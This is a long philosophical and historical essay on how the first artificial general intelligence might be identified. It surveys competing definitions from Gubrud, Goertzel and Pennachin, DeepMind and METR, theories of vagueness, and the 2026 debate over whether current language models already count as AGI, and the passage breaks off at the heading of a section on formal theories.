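# What Would Count as the First Artificial General Intelligence

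## The term and the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at about a human level or better. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all said they intend to build one, according to *AGI*, an overview by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. People disagree about where the line for AGI is and what it would separate, though they often speak of "the first AGI" as if one machine will someday cross a known line.

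Naming the first of anything requires a property, a scale for measuring it and a point on that scale. The first aircraft to fly faster than sound is easy to identify because the property is speed, instruments can measure it, and the speed of sound marks the point. For AGI, people dispute all three. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that the property exists. She argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that different problems call for different abilities, and that some abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, plan badly for the same reason that they learn fast and flexibly. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels in 2023, but Scientific American pointed out that they had not specified which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general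 system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, doubts that there is a point. He said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree even on the year.

Some of this is ordinary vagueness, like that of the word "tall", and some comes from how the term arose.

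### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud (1997) argued that self-replicating factories would make peace between equally matched states unstable, because a state that started its build-up a little late could fall hopelessly behind. He argued that advanced AI could have the same effect without nanotechnology. In his account, people limit how much a country can manufacture and how large a war it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A machine that could replace the human brain would remove that limit.

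Because of this concern, he defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". They must also be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious.

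Few AI researchers noticed. Several years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since specialised AI is real too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, dates this to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. Goertzel's blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (August 2011) says "2002 or so". The title page of Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) uses both names, announcing a forthcoming volume called "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". *As AI advances, the meaning of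 artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) places the coinage in the mid-20th century, but only the ambition dates from then, and the phrase appeared about forty years later.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the new name caught on among researchers who felt that projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time. Goertzel wanted to build a community, and a loose definition suited that purpose. In an interview with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he recalled that many researchers had AGI ambitions but hid them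 to protect their reputations. He helped to organise a first workshop in 2006 and a first full conference in 2008, and kept both open to every technical approach.

Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* eventually appeared with a 2007 copyright date. In the preface, they admit that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". "Loosely speaking", they write, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers built it.

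### How the two definitions differ

Both definitions rule out the specialist program that plays chess and does nothing else. Beyond that they have surprisingly little in common.

Gubrud's definition compares machines with people and includes a practical test, which is whether the machine could do the work wherever industry or the military now needs a human mind. It does not mention self-understanding or self-direction. The 2007 definition includes both, along with learning after construction, but makes no comparison with people. Goertzel and Pennachin left that comparison out deliberately. They considered the phrase "Human-Level Intelligence" and rejected it because people's abilities are very uneven and because it is hard to say what "human-level" would mean for a machine with a quite different design. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*,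 Pennachin and Goertzel describe the aim as a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". This moves further from Gubrud, who had excluded any competence that was not strictly relevant to the application.

A program might run mines, fly aircraft and plan battles as well as the people it replaces, picking up whatever knowledge it needs, yet have no representation of itself and act only on orders. It would be an AGI by Gubrud's definition but not by the 2007 one. Another program might direct itself, handle many sorts of complex problem and keep learning new sorts, but work too slowly and clumsily for any factory to use. It would meet the 2007 definition but not Gubrud's. Whoever built the first program of either kind would have a fair claim to "the first AGI" under only one of the definitions.

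Later writers have also adjusted the old wording. Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", so it reads as covering operations of any kind. METR keeps the words but adopts a narrower working definition: AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even on complex projects that last months. The restriction to non-physical work is typical. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. Gubrud's mine and factory, by contrast, would need physical machinery as well as the AI to run it.

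### A working vocabulary

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, while performance is how well it does any one of them. Deep Blue had very high performance and almost no generality. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and Pennachin and Goertzel make the same point about people. Most humans estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but far better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation, which suggests that much human intelligence is specialised too. If humans are the model for AGI, then AGI cannot require complete generality.

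A definition that uses the phrase "at about a human level" needs to specify which humans, a group called the comparison class. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. METR's working definition refers to experts. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would meet the first standard for that task but not the second.

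A definition that fixes the comparison class must still set a threshold, the point at which a system starts to count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They suggest that a system above the human median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They do not say that AGI begins at either level, and even for the 99th percentile they ask for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions.

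An operational definition specifies the observation or test that would settle whether a term applies to something. Neither the 1997 nor the 2007 definition does this. Nobody has specified how to check for "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding. Most attempts at an operational definition rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are good for comparing AI systems but are weaker evidence of general ability, partly because the answers may have been in a system's training data and partly because test scores leave things out. David Rein, a computer scientist at METR, told Science News that the benchmark results companies publish reveal little about real-world capabilities.

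It also matters whether a model or a whole system is being tested. A model is the trained network. A system is the model plus its instructions, tools and surrounding software, and the part of that software that feeds the model tasks, keeps its notes and passes on its actions is called a harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose the separate parts and people will use the whole. They acknowledge the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web searching if the system can look the events up. They argue that the humans in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

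Finally, AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Science News gives the example of models that answered doctoral-level science questions but could not count the letter r in "strawberry". Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on how one combines its scores, because an average can hide a failure that the lowest score would reveal.

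### Three systems as test cases

Three OpenAI systems, released over three and a half years, show how much the verdicts vary between definitions.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a large language model, meaning a network trained on a great deal of text. It can write prose and computer code and answer questions across many subjects. Microsoft researchers said that year that it showed "sparks of AGI". In one study it appeared to diagnose patients better than physicians did, but Science News reports that comparable models did far worse than doctors in more realistic tests.

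GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and could complete much longer tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports its results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that humans can solve in full. The same model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features designed by OpenAI.

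The comparison doesn't need newer systems. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Rival companies have newer models, but adding one would mix differences between developers with differences between years.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 do not meet Gubrud's definition. Organising a factory takes far longer than an afternoon, and a system that fails half of its four-hour tasks cannot replace people across essentially every phase of industry. Astra's benchmark scores do not show whether it qualifies, because Gubrud's test concerns work such as running a mine or flying a plane. The 2007 definition leaves much more room for interpretation. All three systems solve varied problems, but Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from material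 supplied in a given session. A reader who counts either as learning to solve new problems, and is generous about "reasonable degree", could say that GPT-4 qualified in 2023, while a strict reader could still exclude Astra.

### Meaning, measurement and consequences

Disputes about the first AGI usually mix up three questions: what the term means, how to tell whether a system qualifies, and whether anything important happens when one does.

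What AGI means is partly a matter of choice, but the choice has consequences. Mitchell warned in Scientific American that policies that refer to AGI will apply differently depending on the definition, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no single regulation can fit every definition.

Agreeing on a definition would not solve every problem of measurement. Even if everyone accepted METR's working definition, someone would still have to decide which jobs to sample, how to grade a project that lasts months, and how much human help disqualifies a result. Measurement also depends on the definition. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, told Science News that there is no reliable way to identify AGI because the goal is so poorly defined.

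Whether anything important happens at the AGI threshold is an empirical question, but some definitions settle it in advance. METR lists definitions that include an AI that generates $100 billion in profits and one that brings world economic growth to 10%. If AGI means 10% growth, great economic change accompanies it by definition, and only the timing is uncertain. Under a definition based on mental abilities, that change may come at the threshold, long before it, or not at all.

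Gubrud himself gave a reason to doubt that equality with humans is the most important threshold. He argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably exceed human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to databases and could be copied without twenty years of education. He expected AI to develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". The danger he described depends on machines replacing people in production and war, which they could do while remaining inferior to people in other respects.

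The word "first" also carries assumptions. In the MIRI interview, Goertzel objected to framing safety research as making "the first self-improving intelligent machines" friendly to humans. He thought this favoured certain lines of research from the outset. He preferred to ask how to improve the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI advances beyond the human level, a question that does not depend on there being a first machine. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that it even matters whether today's models are generally intelligent. Science News reports that chatbots have already disrupted school assessments and that scientists are using AI tools to create potentially lifesaving molecules, though there is no consensus on whether AGI is near or already here.

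## Why a line is hard to draw

Many ordinary words have no exact boundary. Nobody can say how many centimetres make a person tall, yet people use the word without trouble because most cases are clear and little depends on the unclear ones. "AGI" also lacks an exact boundary, but that does not explain why informed people disagree even about systems that ought to be clear cases.

### A series of slightly better systems

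Philosophers study blurred edges through the sorites paradox, a puzzle usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for such a puzzle. The cases must be ordered along the dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end of the ordering and not at the other.

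To build a series like this for AGI, imagine that a developer saves a copy of a model after every small step of its training, a million copies in all. Copy 1 produces gibberish. The last copy does everything that a capable person can do at a keyboard. Each copy is a tiny bit better than the one before at some tasks and worse at none. The argument then runs as follows:

- Copy 1 is not an AGI.
- If copy 1 is not an AGI, then copy 2 is not an AGI.
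- If copy 2 is not an AGI, then copy 3 is not an AGI, and so on up the series.
- Therefore copy 1,000,000 is not an AGI.

The same reasoning works in reverse. If the last copy is an AGI and one small step never makes the difference, then the copy that produces gibberish is an AGI too.

The condition that each copy is worse at nothing is artificial. In practice, a newer model may be better at mathematics and worse at something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with "red". When two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, there may be no answer to which is redder. Likewise, there may be no answer to which of two rival companies' models is closer to AGI, and calling one of them the first AGI requires at least being able to rank them.

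Ordinary logic seems to guarantee a first AGI even in the tidy series, which few people would expect. Any non-empty collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. So if at least one copy is an AGI and copy 1 is not, there must be a lowest-numbered AGI, and the copy just before it is almost identical but not an AGI. Philosophers disagree about how much this argument shows.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the proof. On his view, called epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries and vagueness is just ignorance of where they are, so some copy, perhaps number 612,408, is the first AGI. The boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, but nobody can survey all those dispositions, and nobody knows how they determine the boundary.

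Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that where knowledge is inexact, a person can know that a word applies to one case only if it also applies to cases that differ very slightly. If he is right, nobody could know that the first AGI was an AGI, because the copy just before it is not one. An engineer who announced the first AGI at copy 612,408 would be right by luck, and the earliest copy that anyone could know to be an AGI would come later in the series.

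In *The epistemic conception of vagueness*, Wright (1995) argued that an epistemicist must give a reason to believe that sharp cut-offs exist and explain why people cannot find them. The first task is especially hard for AGI. Speakers agree on most uses of "tall", so one can at least imagine that their usage sets a boundary. "AGI" is a new term, and its users disagree even about whether it covers self-direction, so it is hard to believe that their usage singles out one copy in a million. Epistemicists also allow that a boundary may move as usage changes, so a copy that did not qualify under 2007 usage might qualify under 2026 usage without itself changing.

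Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treated vagueness as a gap in meaning, with no hidden boundary to find. In his example, an artificial word, "nice", applies to numbers greater than 15 and does not apply to numbers less than 13. The rule leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided, and people can close the gap by decision in more than one way. Under Fine's theory, called supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

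To illustrate with the three test systems, suppose there are only three acceptable places to draw the line and each model is at least as capable as its predecessor at everything.

| Where the line falls | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | First to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | AGI | AGI | AGI | GPT-4 |
| Middle | not AGI | AGI | AGI | GPT-5 |
| High | not AGI | not AGI | AGI | GPT-6 Astra |

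"One of these three was the first to qualify" is true because it is true in every row, so there is a first AGI. "GPT-5 was the first to qualify" is true in one row and false in the others, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for the other two models, so none of the three is definitely the first AGI.

This still rules some claims out. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both undecided, but "it is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the words more precise makes the blob both. Similarly, if two companies each claim to have built the first AGI, each claim may be undecided, but they cannot both be true.

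The table also shows the theory's weakness. If a stricter critic added a fourth row in which no model qualifies, "one of these three was the first" would no longer be true. Someone has to decide which rows are acceptable, and that question is also vague, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that supervaluationism fails on this point, that Williamson's case for precise boundaries fails too, and that fuzzy logic may do better. In fuzzy logic a sentence can be partly true, so the truth value of "this is an AGI" might rise smoothly from 0 to 1 along the series. That suits a technology that develops gradually, but someone must justify the numbers, and using a single number again assumes that all systems can be ranked in a single order.

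Diana Raffman, another philosopher of vagueness, has described how speakers who finally change their verdict along such a series also become inclined to reclassify some of the cases they have just passed. Similarly, people who come to accept a later AI system as general may decide that an earlier one qualified too, in which case historians would decide afterwards which system was the first AGI.

None of these theories gives a forecaster or a lawyer a date. They agree that no experiment on the borderline copies would find one, either because the fact can't be known or because there is no such fact. Vagueness alone would still be manageable if people agreed roughly where the blurred region was. They could then pick a point inside it and accept a little arbitrariness, as they do with the age of adulthood.

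### What "as good as a human" leaves open

Much of the disagreement comes from choices that definitions leave unstated. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. He calls these hidden parameters.

An AI could be compared with typical adults, with experts, or with the human population as a whole. The last standard is much harder to meet, because no individual can do everything that some human can do. The choice of tasks is equally unsettled. A test that requires an AI to do "half of all human jobs" could mean the jobs that half of all workers hold, or half of the occupations on an official list, which would give a rare trade as much weight as shop work.

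The required reliability also makes a large difference. METR's figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5 is based on a 50% success rate. An employer who needs nine successes in ten would have to give it shorter tasks, so GPT-5 could meet an "afternoon's work" standard at 50% reliability but not at 90%. Similarly, a system that takes a week to produce a correct legal brief, at ten times a lawyer's fee, matches the lawyer only if the definition ignores speed and cost.

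GPT-6 Astra's results show that changing only the harness can determine whether the same model passes the same benchmark. Suppose a contract defined AGI as a score of at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would fail with the standard harness, at 62.7%, and pass with the one that uses OpenAI's features, at 99.9%. If the contract did not specify the harness, both answers would be defensible, and a great deal of money might depend on the choice.

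This differs from vagueness because both versions of the contract are already precise, and making either more precise would not reduce the difference between them.

Aguilera Briones tests one claim against several families of definition, grouped by what they count as an achievement. The claim is that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance support it. It gets no support from definitions that place systems on a scale of capability, compare profiles of mental abilities, or measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions cannot settle the claim without evidence that the systems replace labour. A last group of writers refuses to give a yes or no.

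He sorted and scored the definitions himself, and he says independent raters still need to repeat the exercise. His sources date from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, so some verdicts may have changed. But his central observation does not depend on the scores. DeepMind's scale of levels, a test of human mental abilities and a measure of learning efficiency are, in his words, "not three estimates of one quantity" but three different quantities. A single definition can have the same problem, since the rule for combining its scores can reverse the verdict.

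Definitions also often leave out autonomy. Aguilera Briones asks that a definition state whether an AGI must set its own goals, because otherwise a judge cannot tell whether work done on request counts. He takes no side on whether it must.

### Is the term contested, or is the science young?

One natural reply is that definitions always conflict early in a science. People spoke of hot and cold long before anyone could measure temperature, and early thermometers disagreed. Better theory and instruments eventually settled most of the disputes. If AGI research is at that stage, its definitions should converge as evidence accumulates, and it makes sense to wait.

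Aguilera Briones thinks this is at best part of the explanation, and draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts". These are terms from politics, art and morality whose correct use competent speakers dispute endlessly. The terms both describe and praise, so agreeing on the facts does not settle whether the praise is deserved. Two people can know everything about how a country is governed and still disagree about whether it is a democracy.

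People disagree about what "intelligence" means. The concept has many parts, which people weigh differently, and new cases lead them to revise it. Calling something intelligent is also usually a compliment, and the rival parties know the word is disputed and use the dispute to their advantage. In the argument over "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4, for example, researchers largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

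Aguilera Briones warns that AGI only partly fits Gallie's account. Gallie also required the rival parties to recognise a common exemplar, an original achievement that they all claim to be continuing. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The obvious candidate is the human mind, but Alison Gopnik denies that even humans have general intelligence. A common exemplar ensures that the parties are arguing about the same concept. Without one, "AGI" may be several concepts with the same name, which careful speakers could separate by giving them different labels.

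He therefore relies on only one prediction, that evidence about capabilities will not end the disagreement by itself. That seems right for now, though two decades of disagreement are too short a record to prove it. The prediction also applies better to "first" than to "AGI". A system could eventually satisfy every definition in circulation, and there would then be no reason to argue over whether AGI existed. People would still disagree about which earlier system had been the first, because the definitions would have been met in different years.

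### Replacing the concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested a way to deal with unsatisfactory concepts without waiting for agreement. He called it explication, which means deliberately replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose. His standard example was "fish". Everyday speakers once counted whales as fish, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales. Zoologists had found a concept that supported more general truths about animals, but they had not discovered what the old word had meant all along.

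Carnap said a good replacement for a concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. These qualities can conflict. For example, "Scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness" is exact and simple, but it is far from what people meant by general intelligence.

How fruitful a definition of AGI is depends on its purpose, and Aguilera Briones distinguishes four. A definition for settling contracts and legal duties must allow independent judges to reach the same verdict. A definition for forecasting should follow a measurable trend. One that triggers safety measures should err on the early side, since a false alarm may do less harm than a missed one, though a judge in a contract dispute cannot accept false alarms so easily. A definition that only helps people talk to each other can be fairly loose.

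He designs his own criteria for the first of these jobs. He thinks a definition should come with a test that a system could fail, and should fix a broad range of tasks before anyone sees the results. It should also specify whether autonomy is necessary, specify its comparison class, and apply the same rule over time. He also asks who wrote the definition, who may change it, who certifies that a system has met it, and who profits from a particular verdict. He thinks a company's financial interest does not make its definition wrong, but is a reason to want outside certification.

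If he is right, explication will produce several successors to "AGI", and each may have its own first system. That would disappoint anyone who hoped for one historic date. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) finds the same vagueness in the specifications that engineers and policymakers write for AI systems in general, and treats the leading technical and policy standards as partial responses to it.

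### The case for a real jump

Explication assumes that people must choose where to draw the line, but they might discover one instead. Water turns to ice abruptly, however people define the two. If generality also arrives abruptly, the dispute over definitions could end much as the dispute over heat did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long compared humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet humans have travelled to the moon and chimpanzees have no space programme of any kind. Human ancestors did not evolve separate abilities for chemistry, law and rocketry. On this view, some fairly small change gave them a capacity that extended to all of these at once. A similar change in an AI system might have the same effect, and observers would have little doubt that something had happened.

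The comparison is suggestive but has gaps. The species between humans and their common ancestor with chimpanzees are extinct, so a gradual rise in ability would look like a jump to anyone comparing only living species. Language and culture also let humans accumulate knowledge over thousands of generations, and a single human raised without them would not build a rocket. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) also raised concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability and about what "general intelligence" means in such comparisons.

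The physicist David Deutsch offers a more exact version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He observes that a small improvement sometimes makes a system with limited reach universal. A picture script needs a new sign for each new word, but an alphabet can write every word in a language, including words nobody has coined yet. Deutsch thinks human minds made such a leap and became able to explain anything that can be explained. A mind either has that ability or lacks it, so the series of copies would contain a real boundary.

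Computers are the best example of such a boundary, and Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* uses them as its comparison. ENIAC, an electronic computer of 1945, could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them according to a condition. This made it general-purpose in a way that predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer were not. Later computers are far faster and more reliable, but they are the same kind of machine. The article argues that frontier language models likewise already have the key property of generality, and that people will one day recognise them as the first AGIs despite their faults.

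The most important difference between universal computers and AGI is that mathematicians can define a universal computer exactly and prove that a given design is one, while nobody has a comparable proof for minds. Universality also doesn't make a computer an AGI, since any laptop is universal given enough memory. Even identifying the first computer depends on the criteria chosen. Konrad Zuse's programmable Z3 was running in Germany in 1941, and ENIAC ranks ahead of it only if the machine must be electronic or able to follow different instructions depending on a result.

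The evidence from AI does not rule out a jump, but models' uneven abilities count against the simplest version of it. If one new capacity had appeared, one would expect unrelated abilities to improve together, yet some models answered doctoral-level science questions while failing to count letters. Deutsch could reply that those models had not yet made the jump. If so, the discontinuity view keeps a clear line but excludes current systems, while Noema uses the same idea to include them.

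Even a real jump to generality would not settle the whole dispute. ENIAC was general despite being slow and unreliable, and the first general mind might likewise be poor at most tasks. It would be the first AGI in Deutsch's sense but fall far short of a definition that requires human-level performance.

### The claim that AGI is already here

These problems came together in February 2026, when *Nature* published a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they answered yes.

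They begin from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They ask for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, they do not require a general intelligence to be perfect, master every field, work as a human brain does or surpass humans. No individual person is perfect or masters every field, so they consider it unfair to require either of machines.

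Chen and his co-authors argue by inference to the best explanation, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. People infer each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates. The paper arranges the evidence for machines in three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test requires. The next requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest, revolutionary scientific discovery, is beyond nearly all humans. Chen and his co-authors find that frontier language models have met the lower two, and Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

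According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the comment calls any exact threshold "inevitably arbitrary". It relies on paradigm cases: humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not. It claims that current models have passed through the blurred region of the sorites series. Of the three test systems, GPT-4 belongs on the lower tier because it fell short of olympiad gold. GPT-5, which was six months old when the comment appeared, belongs to the generation the comment refers to, and Astra is more capable still. The comment thus supports the claim that an AGI exists but does not identify the first one.

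Humans and calculators differ in almost every respect, including breadth, autonomy, embodiment and the ability to keep learning. People can agree that humans have general intelligence and calculators don't, and still disagree about which of these differences matters. That agreement therefore doesn't settle how to classify language models, which resemble humans in some of these respects and calculators in others.

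Much of the comment deals with such differences. It argues that intelligence doesn't need a body, since people would credit an alien who communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his mind. It concedes that current models do not form independent goals, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers only when someone asked. It answers critics who say that models lack an internal model of the world by arguing that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different. It compares the falsehoods that models state with confidence to people's false memories. Models also need far more data than children do, but the comment argues that slow learning doesn't reduce the resulting ability, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year.

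Philosophers who discussed the comment on Daily Nous found several of these replies too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines AGI by comparison with humans but dismisses the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. If "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" includes tasks that involve movement, the alien on the radio is intelligent but is not an AGI. Its authors could answer that motor control is not cognitive, but they would then be choosing which tasks count, which their definition leaves open.

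The comparison with the Oracle revives an older disagreement about whether general intelligence requires self-direction. Will Conner, another commenter, suggested that it requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and he complained that the paper merely asserts the opposite. Neither side can settle this by appealing to the original meaning of the term, because Gubrud's 1997 definition requires no self-direction, while the one Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007 does. The answer based on the chess master also depends on a disputed definition. It works if intelligence is the skill someone ends up with, but fails if intelligence is how efficiently they acquire it, as one family of definitions holds.

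Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He argues that an enormous look-up table could, in principle, store a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test without having any intelligence, so behaviour cannot define intelligence. He also thinks it is not biased to trust the same behaviour more in a human than in a machine. An inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including the fact that engineers built the machine to produce human-sounding text. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the shop is full of convincing imitations.

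The look-up table is a successful objection to defining intelligence by behaviour. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, because such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Real models are vastly smaller, so they cannot have stored every answer in advance and must be doing something else. Maudlin is right that size is irrelevant to the conceptual point, but it does help determine the best explanation of a model's behaviour. His stronger point is that evidence about how a system works should count alongside evidence about what it does.

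Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, pursued this second kind of evidence in a reply written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. A short version appeared in *Nature*. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. It gives the example of a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, then did the same with photographs they had never seen. Their success did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

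In one comparison, humans and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final classifications often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the input included a statement of the uncertainty. This weakens the analogy between machine errors and false memories. Both humans and models make mistakes, but people are easier to rely on when they often know that they are guessing.

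Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to frame and check their work. Claims like these about particular systems go out of date quickly, and the studies supporting them date from 2025 or earlier, before Astra.

Their historical claim is more doubtful. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing what AGI has always meant, and they treat economic definitions as a later reinterpretation of an originally cognitive concept. But the early definitions did not share a single standard. The earliest known one, Gubrud's, is based on replacing people in industry and war, which is closer to an economic test than to a cognitive one. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which requires autonomy and learning, supports their claim better.

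Other critics of the "already here" view differ in how much they concede. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores do not show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because available benchmarks do not test for all of them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that current models are already AGI and the claim that they understand nothing. It credits them with substantial functional understanding in limited domains, but not with a body, continuous learning or a stable internal state. It also objects that people who declare AGI mistake broad performance for agency or experience. That objection does not apply to Chen and his co-authors, who say explicitly that intelligence does not require autonomy.

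*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that would produce it. The argument is strongest against people who expect an AGI to work the way a human mind does. Someone who defines AGI by results, as Gubrud did, can accept that nobody will ever model the brain and still ask whether a quite different machine could produce those results.

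In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the Nature comment gets some details wrong, but that the larger problem is its question. He objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use interchangeably with superintelligence and associate with characters such as Commander Data from Star Trek. He also doubts the notion of general intelligence itself, and says the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people treat a convenient label as a single thing. He considers human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so he answers the comment's question yes in one sense and no in another.

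Chen and his co-authors anticipated a version of this. They note that some people deny that general intelligence exists even in humans, call the view coherent, and set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, identified the assumption that general intelligence exists as the important step. Turing had an exact idea of a universal computer, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. A universal machine can imitate any other machine but usually runs far more slowly, and if intelligence includes responding in time, the imitation may be much less intelligent than the original. The best case Easwaran knows for a universal kind of intelligence is a mathematical one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007.

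## Formal theories of general intelligence

A theory can sometimes settle a boundary that ordinary usage leaves unclear. Chemists define gold as the element whose atoms have 79 protons, so they do not argue about which metals count as gold. With a comparable theory of intelligence, people could define what makes a system general and then find out which system had that property first. Legg and Hutter's measure, which they developed from a collection of other people's definitions, is an attempt at such a theory.

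### Seventy definitions

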